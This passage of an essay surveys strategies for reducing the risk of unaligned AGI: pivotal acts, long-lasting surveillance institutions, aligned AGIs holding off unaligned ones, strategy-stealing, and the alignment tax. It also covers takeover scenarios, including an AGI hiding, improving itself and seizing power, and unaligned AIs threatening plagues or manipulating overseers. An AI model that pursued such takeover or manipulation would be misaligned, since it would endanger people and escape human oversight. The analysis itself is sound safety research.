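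A also can't rehearse. Engineers can let an AI play a game millions of times, but they can't repeatedly burn the world's GPUs to see what goes wrong, because people would notice the first attempt. A has to align its AGI in settings where failure is harmless, then rely on that alignment when failure may be fatal. Some problems may appear only once the AGI can overpower its operators, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get this right the first time.

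The operators of the first aligned AGI also have to order it to stop other AGI projects. As of October 2026, no leading laboratory or state has publicly said that it intends to use an AGI in this way. This is weak evidence about private intentions, since an announcement would warn the targets. Many companies and governments want to be first to AGI, but they may want it for profit or military advantage and have no plan to end anyone else's AGI programme. If the operators have no such plan, B can go ahead.

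B may also belong to a government, or be in a country that would treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Bostrom warns that creating a single world authority by force could be damaging and dangerous while its opponents still have significant power. A could try to have its AGI disable opponents' weapons first. But that would make the act much larger and require a more powerful AGI, which MIRI hoped to avoid by keeping the task small.

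### Making the prevention last

An AGI that burned every GPU and then switched itself off would prevent other AGIs only until people made more GPUs. Lasting prevention requires something that keeps looking for new AGI projects and is strong enough to shut them down.

A *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", could prevent others from creating unaligned AGI. It would be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify as well as a dictatorship, and so might a moral code that everyone helped to enforce on everyone else. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligent machine that people would barely notice in daily life, because it would guarantee their security and leave most other things to them. He thinks that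 life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to what A would want. Their argument requires only an AGI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human, not a superintelligence. The AGI also doesn't have to compete with unaligned AI, since the institution can ban it.

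The institution has to preserve an understanding of its purpose. Written laws become harder to apply as the world changes, because nobody can ask the original writers about inventions they never imagined. With AGI, the institution could store a whole mind that understood the ban. When someone invented a new type of computer, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask whether the ban covered the invention.

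Error correction would keep the stored mind intact. The simplest method is to store several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. A single fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread them around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

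Even if its data is stored perfectly, a working AGI's values could change as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting AGIs often to a state that the institution has tested, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among many copies. An institution terrified of change could forbid certain philosophical questions or halt technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could probably prevent all such changes in values, though they are less certain of this than that it could preserve the data.

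The institution would then have to survive its enemies. Governments have fallen to foreign invasions, the deaths of leaders, new technologies, and revolts in which the army changed sides. A world institution would have no foreign neighbours, and its AGI officials and soldiers wouldn't grow old or, if their alignment held, change sides. In the most extreme form of surveillance, a loyal AGI would watch each person at all times. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that much less surveillance would be enough, mainly to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming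 a rival power or escaping into space.

They name a few things that could still break the institution. It might meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself, and in the very distant future it would run out of usable energy. Asteroids and volcanoes would be less of a problem, because AGIs could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun. They are less sure about computer security, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to an attack that disabled everything at once.

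The most worrying threat to A's purpose is an unaligned AGI that is smarter than the AGIs watching it, because they might not understand what it was doing. The institution might therefore have to ban every AI better than its own. If B secretly built one anyway, the institution could fail at the job A created it to do.

Strong alignment is defined by a probability, and showing that a lasting institution is feasible doesn't establish one. Suppose the institution had a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of collapsing within a thousand years would be nearly 10 percent. If one collapse in ten led to a catastrophe from unaligned AGI, this risk alone would nearly reach the 1 percent bound over that period.

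Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume an institution that already dominates the world, or that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up. They describe how A could keep its position, but not how it could reach it. It does help A that the institution wouldn't need to be perfectly stable at first. It could invest enough to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last longer.

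### Critch's objections

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a sequel to an earlier essay against pivotal acts, the AI researcher Andrew Critch continues the best-known case against relying on a single laboratory to stop unsafe AGI projects. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that an unsafe project probably will if the world lets such projects continue. He objects to a laboratory planning to shut down the others by force.

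Critch thinks that planning to use the first aligned AGI to prevent others does harm long before anyone has an AGI. The laboratory has to hire people who can tolerate sabotaging their competitors, and some of them will later work elsewhere. Once the competitors find out, they have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they hurry and take more risks. As the laboratory grows, its employees start to wonder which of their colleagues might turn against the plan. If it does build a powerful AGI, it will be under pressure to act before its rivals can defend themselves. The laboratory's intention to use its lead could therefore shrink that lead and leave less time for alignment. In 2022 Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to favour this approach.

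A could avoid some of this by putting off the question until it had an AGI. A defender of pivotal acts, commenting on Critch's essay, thinks that would be even more dangerous, because people would then rush at the last minute into a plan they should have debated for decades. The commenter doesn't object to looking for gentler alternatives, only to treating pivotal acts as a shameful subject. This is a reasonable defence of open discussion, but it gives less support to a laboratory that makes sabotage its policy.

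Critch also argues that even if *someone* must stop later projects, it doesn't follow that the first laboratory with an AGI must do it, or that it must use the AGI. On the way to AGI, the laboratory will probably develop other startling capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses, provided that AGI developers aren't the ones planning to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he proposes that many people and institutions should change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would take more coordination, but he thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

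One of Critch's examples is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a worldwide network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the plan required a global dictatorship and a lot of violence, and that it sounded milder than burning all the GPUs only because it was vague. These are fair questions, but they don't show that A should do the job itself, because a frightening task may still be better left to governments than to a company.

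The commenter who defended open discussion also distinguishes two meanings of "safer". When American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the resulting shortage did far more harm. Similarly, if careful AGI projects are already slower than careless ones, every extra institution that A has to consult gives B more time to finish.

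Whether Critch's route could work depends largely on how AGI arrives. If its abilities grow over several years in public view, outsiders have time to see the danger and respond. They probably won't have time if one laboratory suddenly has an AGI and its rivals are only months behind. Whether a pivotal act is justified also depends on the risk without one. An act with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would be an improvement if that risk were 95 percent, but an atrocity if it were 10 percent.

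The defenders would not call their plan a desperate gamble, though. The same commenter compares a pivotal act to the specific key for a specific lock, and believes most of humanity's hope lies in someone carrying one out. A critic in the same discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent, and expected AI to develop more continuously, so that many small changes could add up.

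### Crime and tyranny

Destroying a competitor's computers is a crime almost everywhere. Defenders of pivotal acts reply by comparing them to firefighting, where nobody holds a vote while the building burns. But firefighters act under laws that people agreed on beforehand, and anyone can see the fire. A would decide for itself that B's AGI was dangerous and its own was not, and it would gain enormous power from that decision. The comparison fits a group of states with public authority to act much better than it fits a company, but such a plan is already close to using an AGI to enforce legal limits.

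A gentler act would weaken the objection without removing it. One commenter on Critch's essay suggested using AGI to create fast-running digital copies of human brains to monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene only in dangerous ones. B might then lose one data centre while everyone else kept their chips. But B would still have had no say, and A's AGI would have to be able to copy a human brain before other laboratories' AGIs became dangerous.

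The danger of tyranny is harder to deal with, because anyone who can close every AGI project in the world can do much else besides. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. People can flee a badly run country today, and its neighbours may overtake it, intervene or at least show its citizens another way to live, but a singleton would have no neighbours. The error correction and loyal AGIs that could preserve a ban for a million years could also preserve a dictatorship for that long. Such a dictatorship could even pass the test for strong alignment if a human were still in charge.

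Bostrom answers that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. Soares advises anyone with this much power to leave no fingerprints on the future, which means ending the danger without imposing their own idea of a good world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. All of this depends on A's leaders choosing to limit themselves when nobody else can make them. They would also have to decide whether voters could repeal the ban itself. If so, the risk from unaligned AGI would return whenever a majority grew tired of the ban, and if not, A would have made that choice for everyone who came later.

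## The view that aligned AGIs could hold off unaligned ones

If aligned AGIs could defeat any unaligned AGI that laboratory B launched, nobody would have to prevent the launch. L, the number of dangerous systems per year, would not have to fall if q, the chance that each one causes a catastrophe, became tiny. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Otto Barten (2023) names this as a third way to end the risk, besides a pivotal act and lasting regulation. He expects attack to beat defence and says that most people find the third way unrealistic. A reader who disagreed argued for it in a comment on his post.

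### A lead that latecomers can't close

The commenter starts with AGIs that people can trust to do AI research and to run industry and security forces. These AGIs advance technology as far as anyone can, then build industry in space from resources that nobody owns. B's unaligned AGI arrives later, with only a few data centres against their industrial civilisation. Even if it learns everything they know, they can hold it off by outproducing it, without having to stay cleverer.

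A small force with the right weapon sometimes beats a larger one, so the commenter considers what B's AGI might use. Physical barriers, detectors and sterilising equipment would defend against a pathogen. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argues for the same defences in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). They work against any pathogen, people can install them before an attack, and they are of little use to an attacker. He thinks they could end the danger from pandemics and biological weapons.

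An attacker with a small budget can find only some software flaws, and defenders who spend vastly more would probably find and repair the same ones first. A rich enough civilisation could send millions of drones and interceptors against each attempted nuclear missile attack. People could also live far apart in space and keep backups of their minds.

Some weapon might still be unstoppable. The commenter's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physical vacuum that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The larger civilisation would probably discover the danger first, and could then ban the research by treaty or, if that failed, by force. So even this optimistic view allows enforced prevention, though only by defenders already too strong for anyone to fight. The commenter thinks people want a general ban on other AGIs mainly because they doubt anyone can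 align an AGI well enough to trust it with such rapid growth.

A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* considers the burden of proof for this view very high, because aligned AIs would need a defence against every dangerous technology and enough time to deploy it. If they had a 99 percent chance of being ready for each of ten technologies, and these chances were independent, they would have only about a 90 percent chance of being ready for all ten. The chances probably aren't independent, since the same wealth and research would help with all ten, but that also means a civilisation that fell behind could be unprepared for several at once.

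The total risk depends heavily on whether the defenders' resources grow faster than newcomers' do. Suppose builders launch two unaligned systems a year, each system starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's resources, and its chance of winning equals its share. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.02 percent a year, or 18 percent over a thousand years. If the defenders' wealth doubles every ten years and newcomers start with no more than before, the share a newcomer starts with halves every ten years. The risk over all future time is then about 0.3 percent, well within the 1 percent bound. But in a richer world, B would probably be richer too. If newcomers' resources grew as fast as everyone else's, their share and the annual risk would stay constant.

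Barten replied that aligned AGIs do what people want, and people may not want a huge industrial base in space run by machines. It would frighten them even if every expert vouched for it, and a democracy could take a long time to approve one. He added that an AI able to take over the world may arrive before an AI able to build industry in space. The commenter answered that industrial growth in space could let one country safely disarm its nuclear rivals, so governments couldn't ignore it. They would have to agree to hold back and verify the agreement, or expand fast themselves. This makes expansion more likely but less safe, because it would begin as a race between nuclear powers.

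*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that the police forces, armies and companies controlling the defending AGIs may have no mandate to leave Earth. An unaligned AGI that escaped into space could then gather resources undisturbed and build, say, a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or steer a large asteroid towards Earth. To be safe, defenders would have to mobilise enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the resources they left unused. One reader objected that a cheap projectile from Earth could wreck an enormous, thin structure in space, but an AGI could start further out, where it would go unseen for longer. The same requirement would apply to undiscovered science, where it is much harder to meet because nobody knows which weapons remain undiscovered.

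### Copying the other side's strategy

Suppose people hold 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AIs hold the other 1 percent. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a reason to think that people would keep about 99 percent, even though the unaligned AIs seem to have an advantage because they may know exactly what they want while people are still working that out.

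The term comes from a proof that, in certain symmetrical board games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

Christiano applies a similar idea to influence over the long-run future:

1. An unaligned AI with a distant goal first has to acquire things such as money, computers and allies.
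2. These things are useful for almost any goal. If the AI finds a good way to make money, an aligned AI with the same resources can do the same and put the money in its own account.
3. People with 99 times the unaligned AI's resources can divide into 99 groups of its size, and each group can do as well as the AI does.
4. The unaligned AI therefore ends up with about 1 percent of the influence, and people keep 99 percent.

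The strategy-stealing assumption is that step 2 always works. Whatever an unaligned AI can do to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can do something analogous and gain about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. Christiano says he has no clean argument for this, but he treats it as a reasonable default and looks for exceptions.

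A majority can copy a minority's strategies more easily than the reverse. For example, someone can gain influence by dealing mainly with people who share their values, but this works better when more people share them, so a minority can't get as much from it as a majority can.

### Taylor's theorem

The idea of dividing the majority into groups comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action from the same set. Player *i* receives a nonnegative share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ), where A₁ to Aₙ are the players' actions and X is an unknown fact about the world that may affect the result. The shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping the players along with their actions only swaps their shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. Each player belongs to exactly one coalition, and a coalition's policy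 is a probability distribution over the combined actions of its members.

Taylor proves that in a symmetric unit-sum game, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation. The policy that achieves this can depend on the other coalitions' policies, but it works for every value of X.

The 99 percent case corresponds to k = 100. Suppose there are a thousand players with equal resources, ten unaligned and 990 aligned. The aligned players form 99 teams of ten. Each team chooses its actions at random from the same distribution as the unaligned ten, independently of the other teams. Counting the unaligned ten, a hundred teams now play in the same way, so by symmetry each has the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each team's expected share is one hundredth, and the 99 aligned teams together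 have an expected share of 99 percent.

The aligned players don't need to know X. If it is unclear which resources will matter most, they can copy the unaligned players' bets without knowing which bets are good. But they need to know the unaligned players' policy, including the probability of each action. Taylor points out that small coalitions can probably spy on large ones more easily than the reverse. The proof partly allows for this, because the 99 teams don't have to share any secret with each other.

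In some games, a majority that shares a secret can win much more than its proportional share. Suppose everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number divide the prize. A coalition with 51 percent of the players can choose one number at random and have all its members pick it. Each outsider has only a 1 percent chance of guessing it, so the coalition expects at least 99 percent of the prize, though a single spy could ruin this plan by telling the outsiders the number.

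A majority can also end up with less than its proportional share. Suppose five players each start with 20 percent of a prize and choose red or blue. If both colours appear, everyone in the larger group pays 10 percent of the prize to each person in the smaller group. A team of two can choose one red and one blue. The other three players then do best by splitting two against one, which leaves them with half the prize instead of the 60 percent they started with. A reader of Taylor's post found that in some games, coalitions with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. The theorem does guarantee 99 percent of the prize to coalitions with exactly 99 percent of the players.

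But that figure is an average over possible outcomes. A lottery that gives each of the thousand players an equal chance of winning everything is also a symmetric unit-sum game. The aligned players expect 99 percent of the prize on average but have a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. If getting nothing meant extinction, a single contest like this would use up the whole 1 percent bound on risk. Keeping most of the universe on average, as Christiano hopes to, is therefore a different aim from strong alignment.

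The symmetry is also hard to find outside a game. The best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already owns, so an aligned AI on one continent can't simply repeat what an unaligned AI did on another. Taylor suggests treating an action as a general method for turning one's situation into a plan for gaining resources, but says it isn't obvious how anyone could infer such a method from another agent's behaviour and copy it.

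### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which his assumption could fail, and he thinks the most important is a failure to solve alignment in the ordinary sense. If every very smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be useful only to someone who wanted paperclips. One reader asked how people could have 99 percent of the resources in a world with unaligned AIs, since an alignment failure would probably leave the AIs with most of them. The reader suggested that this could happen if AI develops gradually, people mostly solve alignment, and somebody then builds an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice. Laboratory B fits this scenario if it starts late and small.

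Other exceptions arise because a war can destroy what the two sides are competing for, whereas the shares in a unit-sum game always add up to 1. Suppose that 99 percent of agents have one set of values and 1 percent have another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy the threat if it cares too much about the world to carry it out. An AI that doesn't mind a high risk of extinction can also use dangerous technologies that more cautious AIs avoid.

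In a game from the debate over Christiano's essay, the side that cares more about avoiding destruction surrenders. The first side can press a button, pass it to the second side or surrender. Whoever presses the button has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying both sides. If the first side passes, the second has the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The first side values its own victory at 3, the other side's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. The second side values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

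The second side would press the button, because 60 percent is better than 50. The first side can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders even though it had the button first. People facing extinction would not value the other side's victory at 2. If they valued it at 0, they would press the button and accept a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

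Aligned AIs also have to protect humans, who are vulnerable in ways that machines aren't. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. It can also try to manipulate the people whose wishes an aligned AI follows. Christiano suggests that people could limit who can speak to them, and that in an extreme case the aligned AIs could store humans safely and revive them later. Most people would hate both measures, and he thinks storing humans will almost certainly be unnecessary.

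Simple aims may be easier to pursue than human values. Developers can train an AI more easily when they can check whether it has achieved its goal, and groups can coordinate more easily around a simple goal. People might also be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtler one. In a talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith worries that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering could lose out to "locust-like" values of growth and power for their own sake, even after people have solved technical alignment. This might happen gradually, without an attack that anyone could repel.

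Obedience could put aligned AGIs at a further disadvantage. One critic argued that an AGI that goes along with its owner's mistakes will lose to one that plans superhumanly for a single goal, and that people can't copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that owners wouldn't have to choose the strategy in detail. They could ask the AGI to gain influence that they would control and could use later, and let it judge which resources were worth having. If this works, an aligned AGI can compete without pursuing a goal of its own. Whether anyone can build an AGI that plans so far ahead and still accepts correction is part of the ordinary alignment problem.

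Copying also takes time. One commenter compared the contest to a duel between two equally fast gunmen, in which a man who waits to see the other shoot has waited too long. The commenter thought that, with present technology, a hidden group using AI to destroy humanity would have a good chance of success with only 0.25 percent of the world's resources, partly because its victims wouldn't know they had an enemy. Another reader objected that the assumption only requires people to have some equally good strategy available, not to wait and then imitate. That is a fair reading, but the equally good strategy in a duel is to shoot first, and people can't do that if they don't know the duel has begun.

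A writer of scenario forecasts agreed that a friendly AI could prepare against any particular weapon, but thought AI might improve so quickly that a rival six months behind would be too late. This supports the argument from resources if the aligned AGIs are six months ahead, but supports the opposite conclusion if the first AGI with a decisive lead is unaligned.

### Obedient AGIs in many hands

The discussion so far has treated the defenders as a single coalition, but the first AGIs may belong to rivals. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argued in 2024 that people could solve alignment and die anyway. He expects early AGIs to follow their owners' instructions instead of acting for humanity as a whole, because such AGIs are probably easier to build and people in charge like power. Unless AI improves very suddenly, he doubts the first owner will use its AGI to stop the others, partly because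 the attempt would be difficult and could lead to nuclear war.

More and more people would then own AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs better versions of itself. Herd thinks that sooner or later one owner will tell their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build robot factories underground or far from Earth and develop new weapons until it had one that would work. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because the loser would have no chance to retaliate. Each owner would prefer that everybody held back but is safer attacking than waiting to see if others do.

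Dividing the defenders into 99 teams doesn't protect them against this, because any of the teams could become the attacker. Some of the outcomes Herd fears, such as a dictatorship, would be compatible with strong alignment, but others would not, such as a war in which someone orders an AGI to win even if it has to kill nearly everyone. An owner in a hurry could also let an AGI improve itself before anyone had checked that its successors would be obedient.

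Readers challenged several parts of this argument. One pointed out that Herd seems to claim both that a first strike would win and that a pivotal act would be too difficult. An attack that can defeat every other AGI and keep new ones from appearing is a pivotal act. Herd agreed but replied that a successful act could still be difficult and bloody. A cautious owner might put it off until it was even bloodier, and the person who finally did it might be the worst of the owners.

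Another reader thought that only biotechnology favours attackers as strongly as Herd assumes. If so, the physical defences that Shulman describes could remove much of the danger. A third reader pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a winner-take-all contest was likely to end in disaster, the AGIs would warn their owners and could propose a way to cooperate. This might restrain governments that fear a disaster, but not the doomsday cult.

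Several readers thought the danger would be too obvious for governments to let AGIs spread unchecked. Herd agreed that people would notice, but asked how a world with many AGIs would stay safe. One reader asked what keeps the present world safe, since nuclear and biological weapons already favour attackers. Herd replied that AGI might let someone win without being destroyed in return, and that it might spread far more widely than nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Another reader suggested that having more nuclear powers strengthens deterrence, because an aggressor has to fear all the others. But deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, and an AGI that had spent years in hiding could make that very hard.

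After the discussion, Herd concluded that nobody had offered a workable solution for a world with many AGIs. He thought people might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences, though not indefinitely unless the AIs invented better ways to cooperate. The number of owners matters even if each one is unlikely to attack. If each has a one in a thousand chance of attacking in a given year, five owners have a 78 percent chance of getting through fifty years without an attack, while five hundred have only a 61 percent chance of getting through one year.

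He now hopes that the first people who talk to a superhuman AGI and think about world politics will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development. They would offer other countries a share of the benefits and use their own AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then use the AGI to work out how to align a successor with humanity's values, and let that successor act on its own before someone ruthless gained control.

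## The view that nobody would build unaligned AGI if safety cost nothing

Laboratory B may have built its AGI without A's safety method because the method was secret or too burdensome. If A published a free, quick method that didn't reduce performance, B would have strong reason to use it, since almost nobody wants an AGI that acts against its owner. L, the number of dangerous systems per year, would fall because builders were acting in their own interest, without anyone having to shut B down or defeat its AGI.

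Christiano has built much of his research around this hope. He wants safe AI that can compete with the best unsafe AI that could be built with the same technology. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, he claims that if people can build AI that is both efficient and safe, they have dealt with the most serious concerns, however badly society coordinates.

### Why cheap safety might be enough

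Christiano calls a system *efficient* if it is as cheap and effective at its task as anything else people could build at the time. He calls it *safe* if it does what its user would want, so the user keeps control of whatever money or influence it gains. He measures efficiency by comparing the system's cost with that of the cheapest system that could do the same job, and safety by the share of the output that the user can expect to keep. In his simplest model, the amount the user gets is efficiency multiplied by safety.

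Suppose a safe AGI is 90 percent efficient and its owner keeps everything it produces, while an unsafe one is fully efficient. A selfish owner will choose the safe one unless they expect to keep more than 90 percent of what the unsafe one produces. If the safe AGI were also fully efficient, the unsafe one could never be the better choice.

This model leaves out everyone except the owner. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) calls safety a common good and says developers have too little incentive to provide it when the risk is human extinction. If skipping a safety step adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the builder's own risk of dying rises by only that much, but the expected death toll is 800,000. A builder might accept that personal risk to save a few months. Safety that takes no extra time or money helps because builders can choose it without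 having to care about anyone else's risk.

Christiano guesses that society has a good chance of coping if safe AI is 10 percent less efficient than unsafe AI, but probably couldn't cope with a tenfold gap. So he would rather see researchers raise safe AI's efficiency from 10 percent to 90 percent of unsafe AI's than from 1 percent to 10 percent, and he doesn't think they need to concentrate on the last 10 percent.

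The size of the gap matters because investments compound. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply an investor's influence, relative to everyone else's, by 30 to 1,000 every decade. At the lower figure, unsafe AIs that began with 0.1 percent of the world's wealth would have about 3 percent after ten years and nearly half after twenty. With a 10 percent advantage, their wealth might grow by 4.4 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 4 percent, and they would need about 1,800 years to reach half.

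A small gap therefore leaves plenty of time to respond, as long as the danger comes from unsafe AIs gradually getting richer. But if an AGI in a single data centre could kill everyone, it wouldn't have to get rich first. Christiano's argument then works only if safety that costs little stops people from building such a system.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is what a builder gives up to make an AI system safe, and much of it isn't money. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Christiano made the term popular. At one extreme, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls "No Tax", a builder loses nothing by aligning a system. At the other, aligning the system makes it useless, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Between these extremes, society can make builders willing to accept the loss or find alignment methods that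 reduce it.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, divided the cost of safety into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned system. A *development tax* covers researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate the system's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before the system is ready for use.

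Leike suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned system needs to match an unaligned one. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the performance tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 30 percent more computing. (Leike gives 40 percent because he counts all four attempts instead of just the three extra ones.) He thinks even a 10 percent performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market where customers can easily switch.

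He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment process took about nine months at first, and later about three. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but a development tax like this one might shrink as models grow. Most of the work would have cost about the same for a model ten times larger, so its share of the total would have been smaller. Christiano wants the share of resources needed for alignment in general to approach zero as systems become more powerful.

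One part of the tax, the cost of human checking, is likely to grow, though. If a person earning $50 an hour spends an hour checking AI work that costs $50, the check doubles the price. Once the same work costs 50 cents, the check costs a hundred times as much as the work. Christiano concludes that efficient systems must eventually need almost no human labour, so a free safety method can't depend on people reading everything an AGI does. Leike also warns that current methods will stop working when people can no longer judge an AI's answers, so getting faster at using them doesn't show that aligning later systems will be quick.

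How much each part matters depends on what the builders are competing over. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a hypothetical project that builds an AI twice as capable as its rival's and half as expensive, but 100 days later. If the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that its owners gain control of the world, the later project loses. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, the delay hardly matters and the later project probably wins. In a long political struggle between powerful factions, Kokotajlo expects the quality of their AI advisers to matter much more than the price.

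A sudden advance could also make a high tax tolerable. Christiano's example is a safe AI that takes ten weeks to gain control of the world when an unsafe one would have taken one week. The delay is acceptable if the nearest rival is a year behind but disastrous if it is a month behind. He thinks such a sudden advance is unlikely. A tax well above zero can therefore be low enough for the actual competition, but it may become too high when a rival catches up. Carlsmith's "fully competitive safety", which has to withstand even extremely incautious rivals, leaves much less room for such a tax.

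Even a perfect training method might leave some alignment tax, because people want their AIs to behave decently. An aligned AGI running a company wouldn't poison a river to save money unless its owner wanted it to, whereas an unaligned one might. Kokotajlo raises this as a general worry about aligned AIs competing with unaligned ones. He thinks the gains from behaving badly may be small, in which case they would matter only if competition were extremely intense.

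### What safety training costs today

Researchers can already measure one part of the tax, the ability a model loses when they train it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training them to reason made them less safe. Further safety training restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning.

Other results are similar, though researchers have found ways to reduce the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on human feedback made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models recovered more of the lost ability than the other remedies tried, but a slight loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning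 Models* (2026) lists newer remedies. One group of researchers keeps the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning unchanged, and another balanced safety and reasoning better by using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems the better view, because the tax can be negative. Leike reports that people judging answers to real users' prompts preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The larger model had more raw ability, but it hadn't been trained to help users. If all alignment made models more useful in this way, companies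 would compete to do it.

But people notice right away when a chatbot ignores their instructions, and they may not notice that an AGI is waiting for a chance to seize power. Customers will pay to fix the first problem but have less reason to pay to fix the second, particularly if the more dangerous system is just as pleasant to use. None of these experiments measured what it would cost to make a takeover-capable system safe, and nobody can measure that until researchers have a method that works. The experiments show that small losses of performance are common even for a much easier task.

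### Three kinds of builder

Suppose researchers find such a method, and it is public and costs nothing. Whether people then stop building unaligned AGI depends on why they were building it.

A careful builder who wants a safe system can still build an unaligned one by mistake. An engineer might misconfigure the training, or the method might have a rare flaw that the tests don't catch. Making safety cheaper doesn't correct either error, although the builder could spend the savings on more tests. The risk depends on how reliable the method is, and the required reliability rises with the number of builders. If 1,000 developers can build AGI, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of building an unaligned one, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

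| Capable developers | Chance that each builds an unaligned AGI in a given year | Chance of at least one within a year | Chance of at least one within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

Making a method a hundred times more reliable only offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of developers. If a single unaligned AGI were always fatal, 1,000 developers could stay within the 1 percent bound for a century only if each had about a one in ten million chance of failure per year. If defenders stopped all but one in a thousand unaligned AGIs, each developer's chance of failure could be about one in ten thousand per year.

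Developers who all use the same free alignment method could also fail together. Suppose the chance of a failure is only 0.1 percent a year, but any failure affects everyone at once. A failure would then produce a thousand unaligned AGIs and might leave no aligned ones to fight them. Defences that rely on aligned AGIs outnumbering unaligned ones would be useless in that case.

A hurried builder, such as B, knows about the safe method but skips it to save time or money. Christiano's argument is strongest here, because a tax of zero removes this motive. A zero tax also helps with some builders who doubt the danger, since a sceptic might well adopt a free precaution that they would never have paid for. Carlsmith suggests giving incautious developers better information about the risks and sharing techniques that make caution easier.

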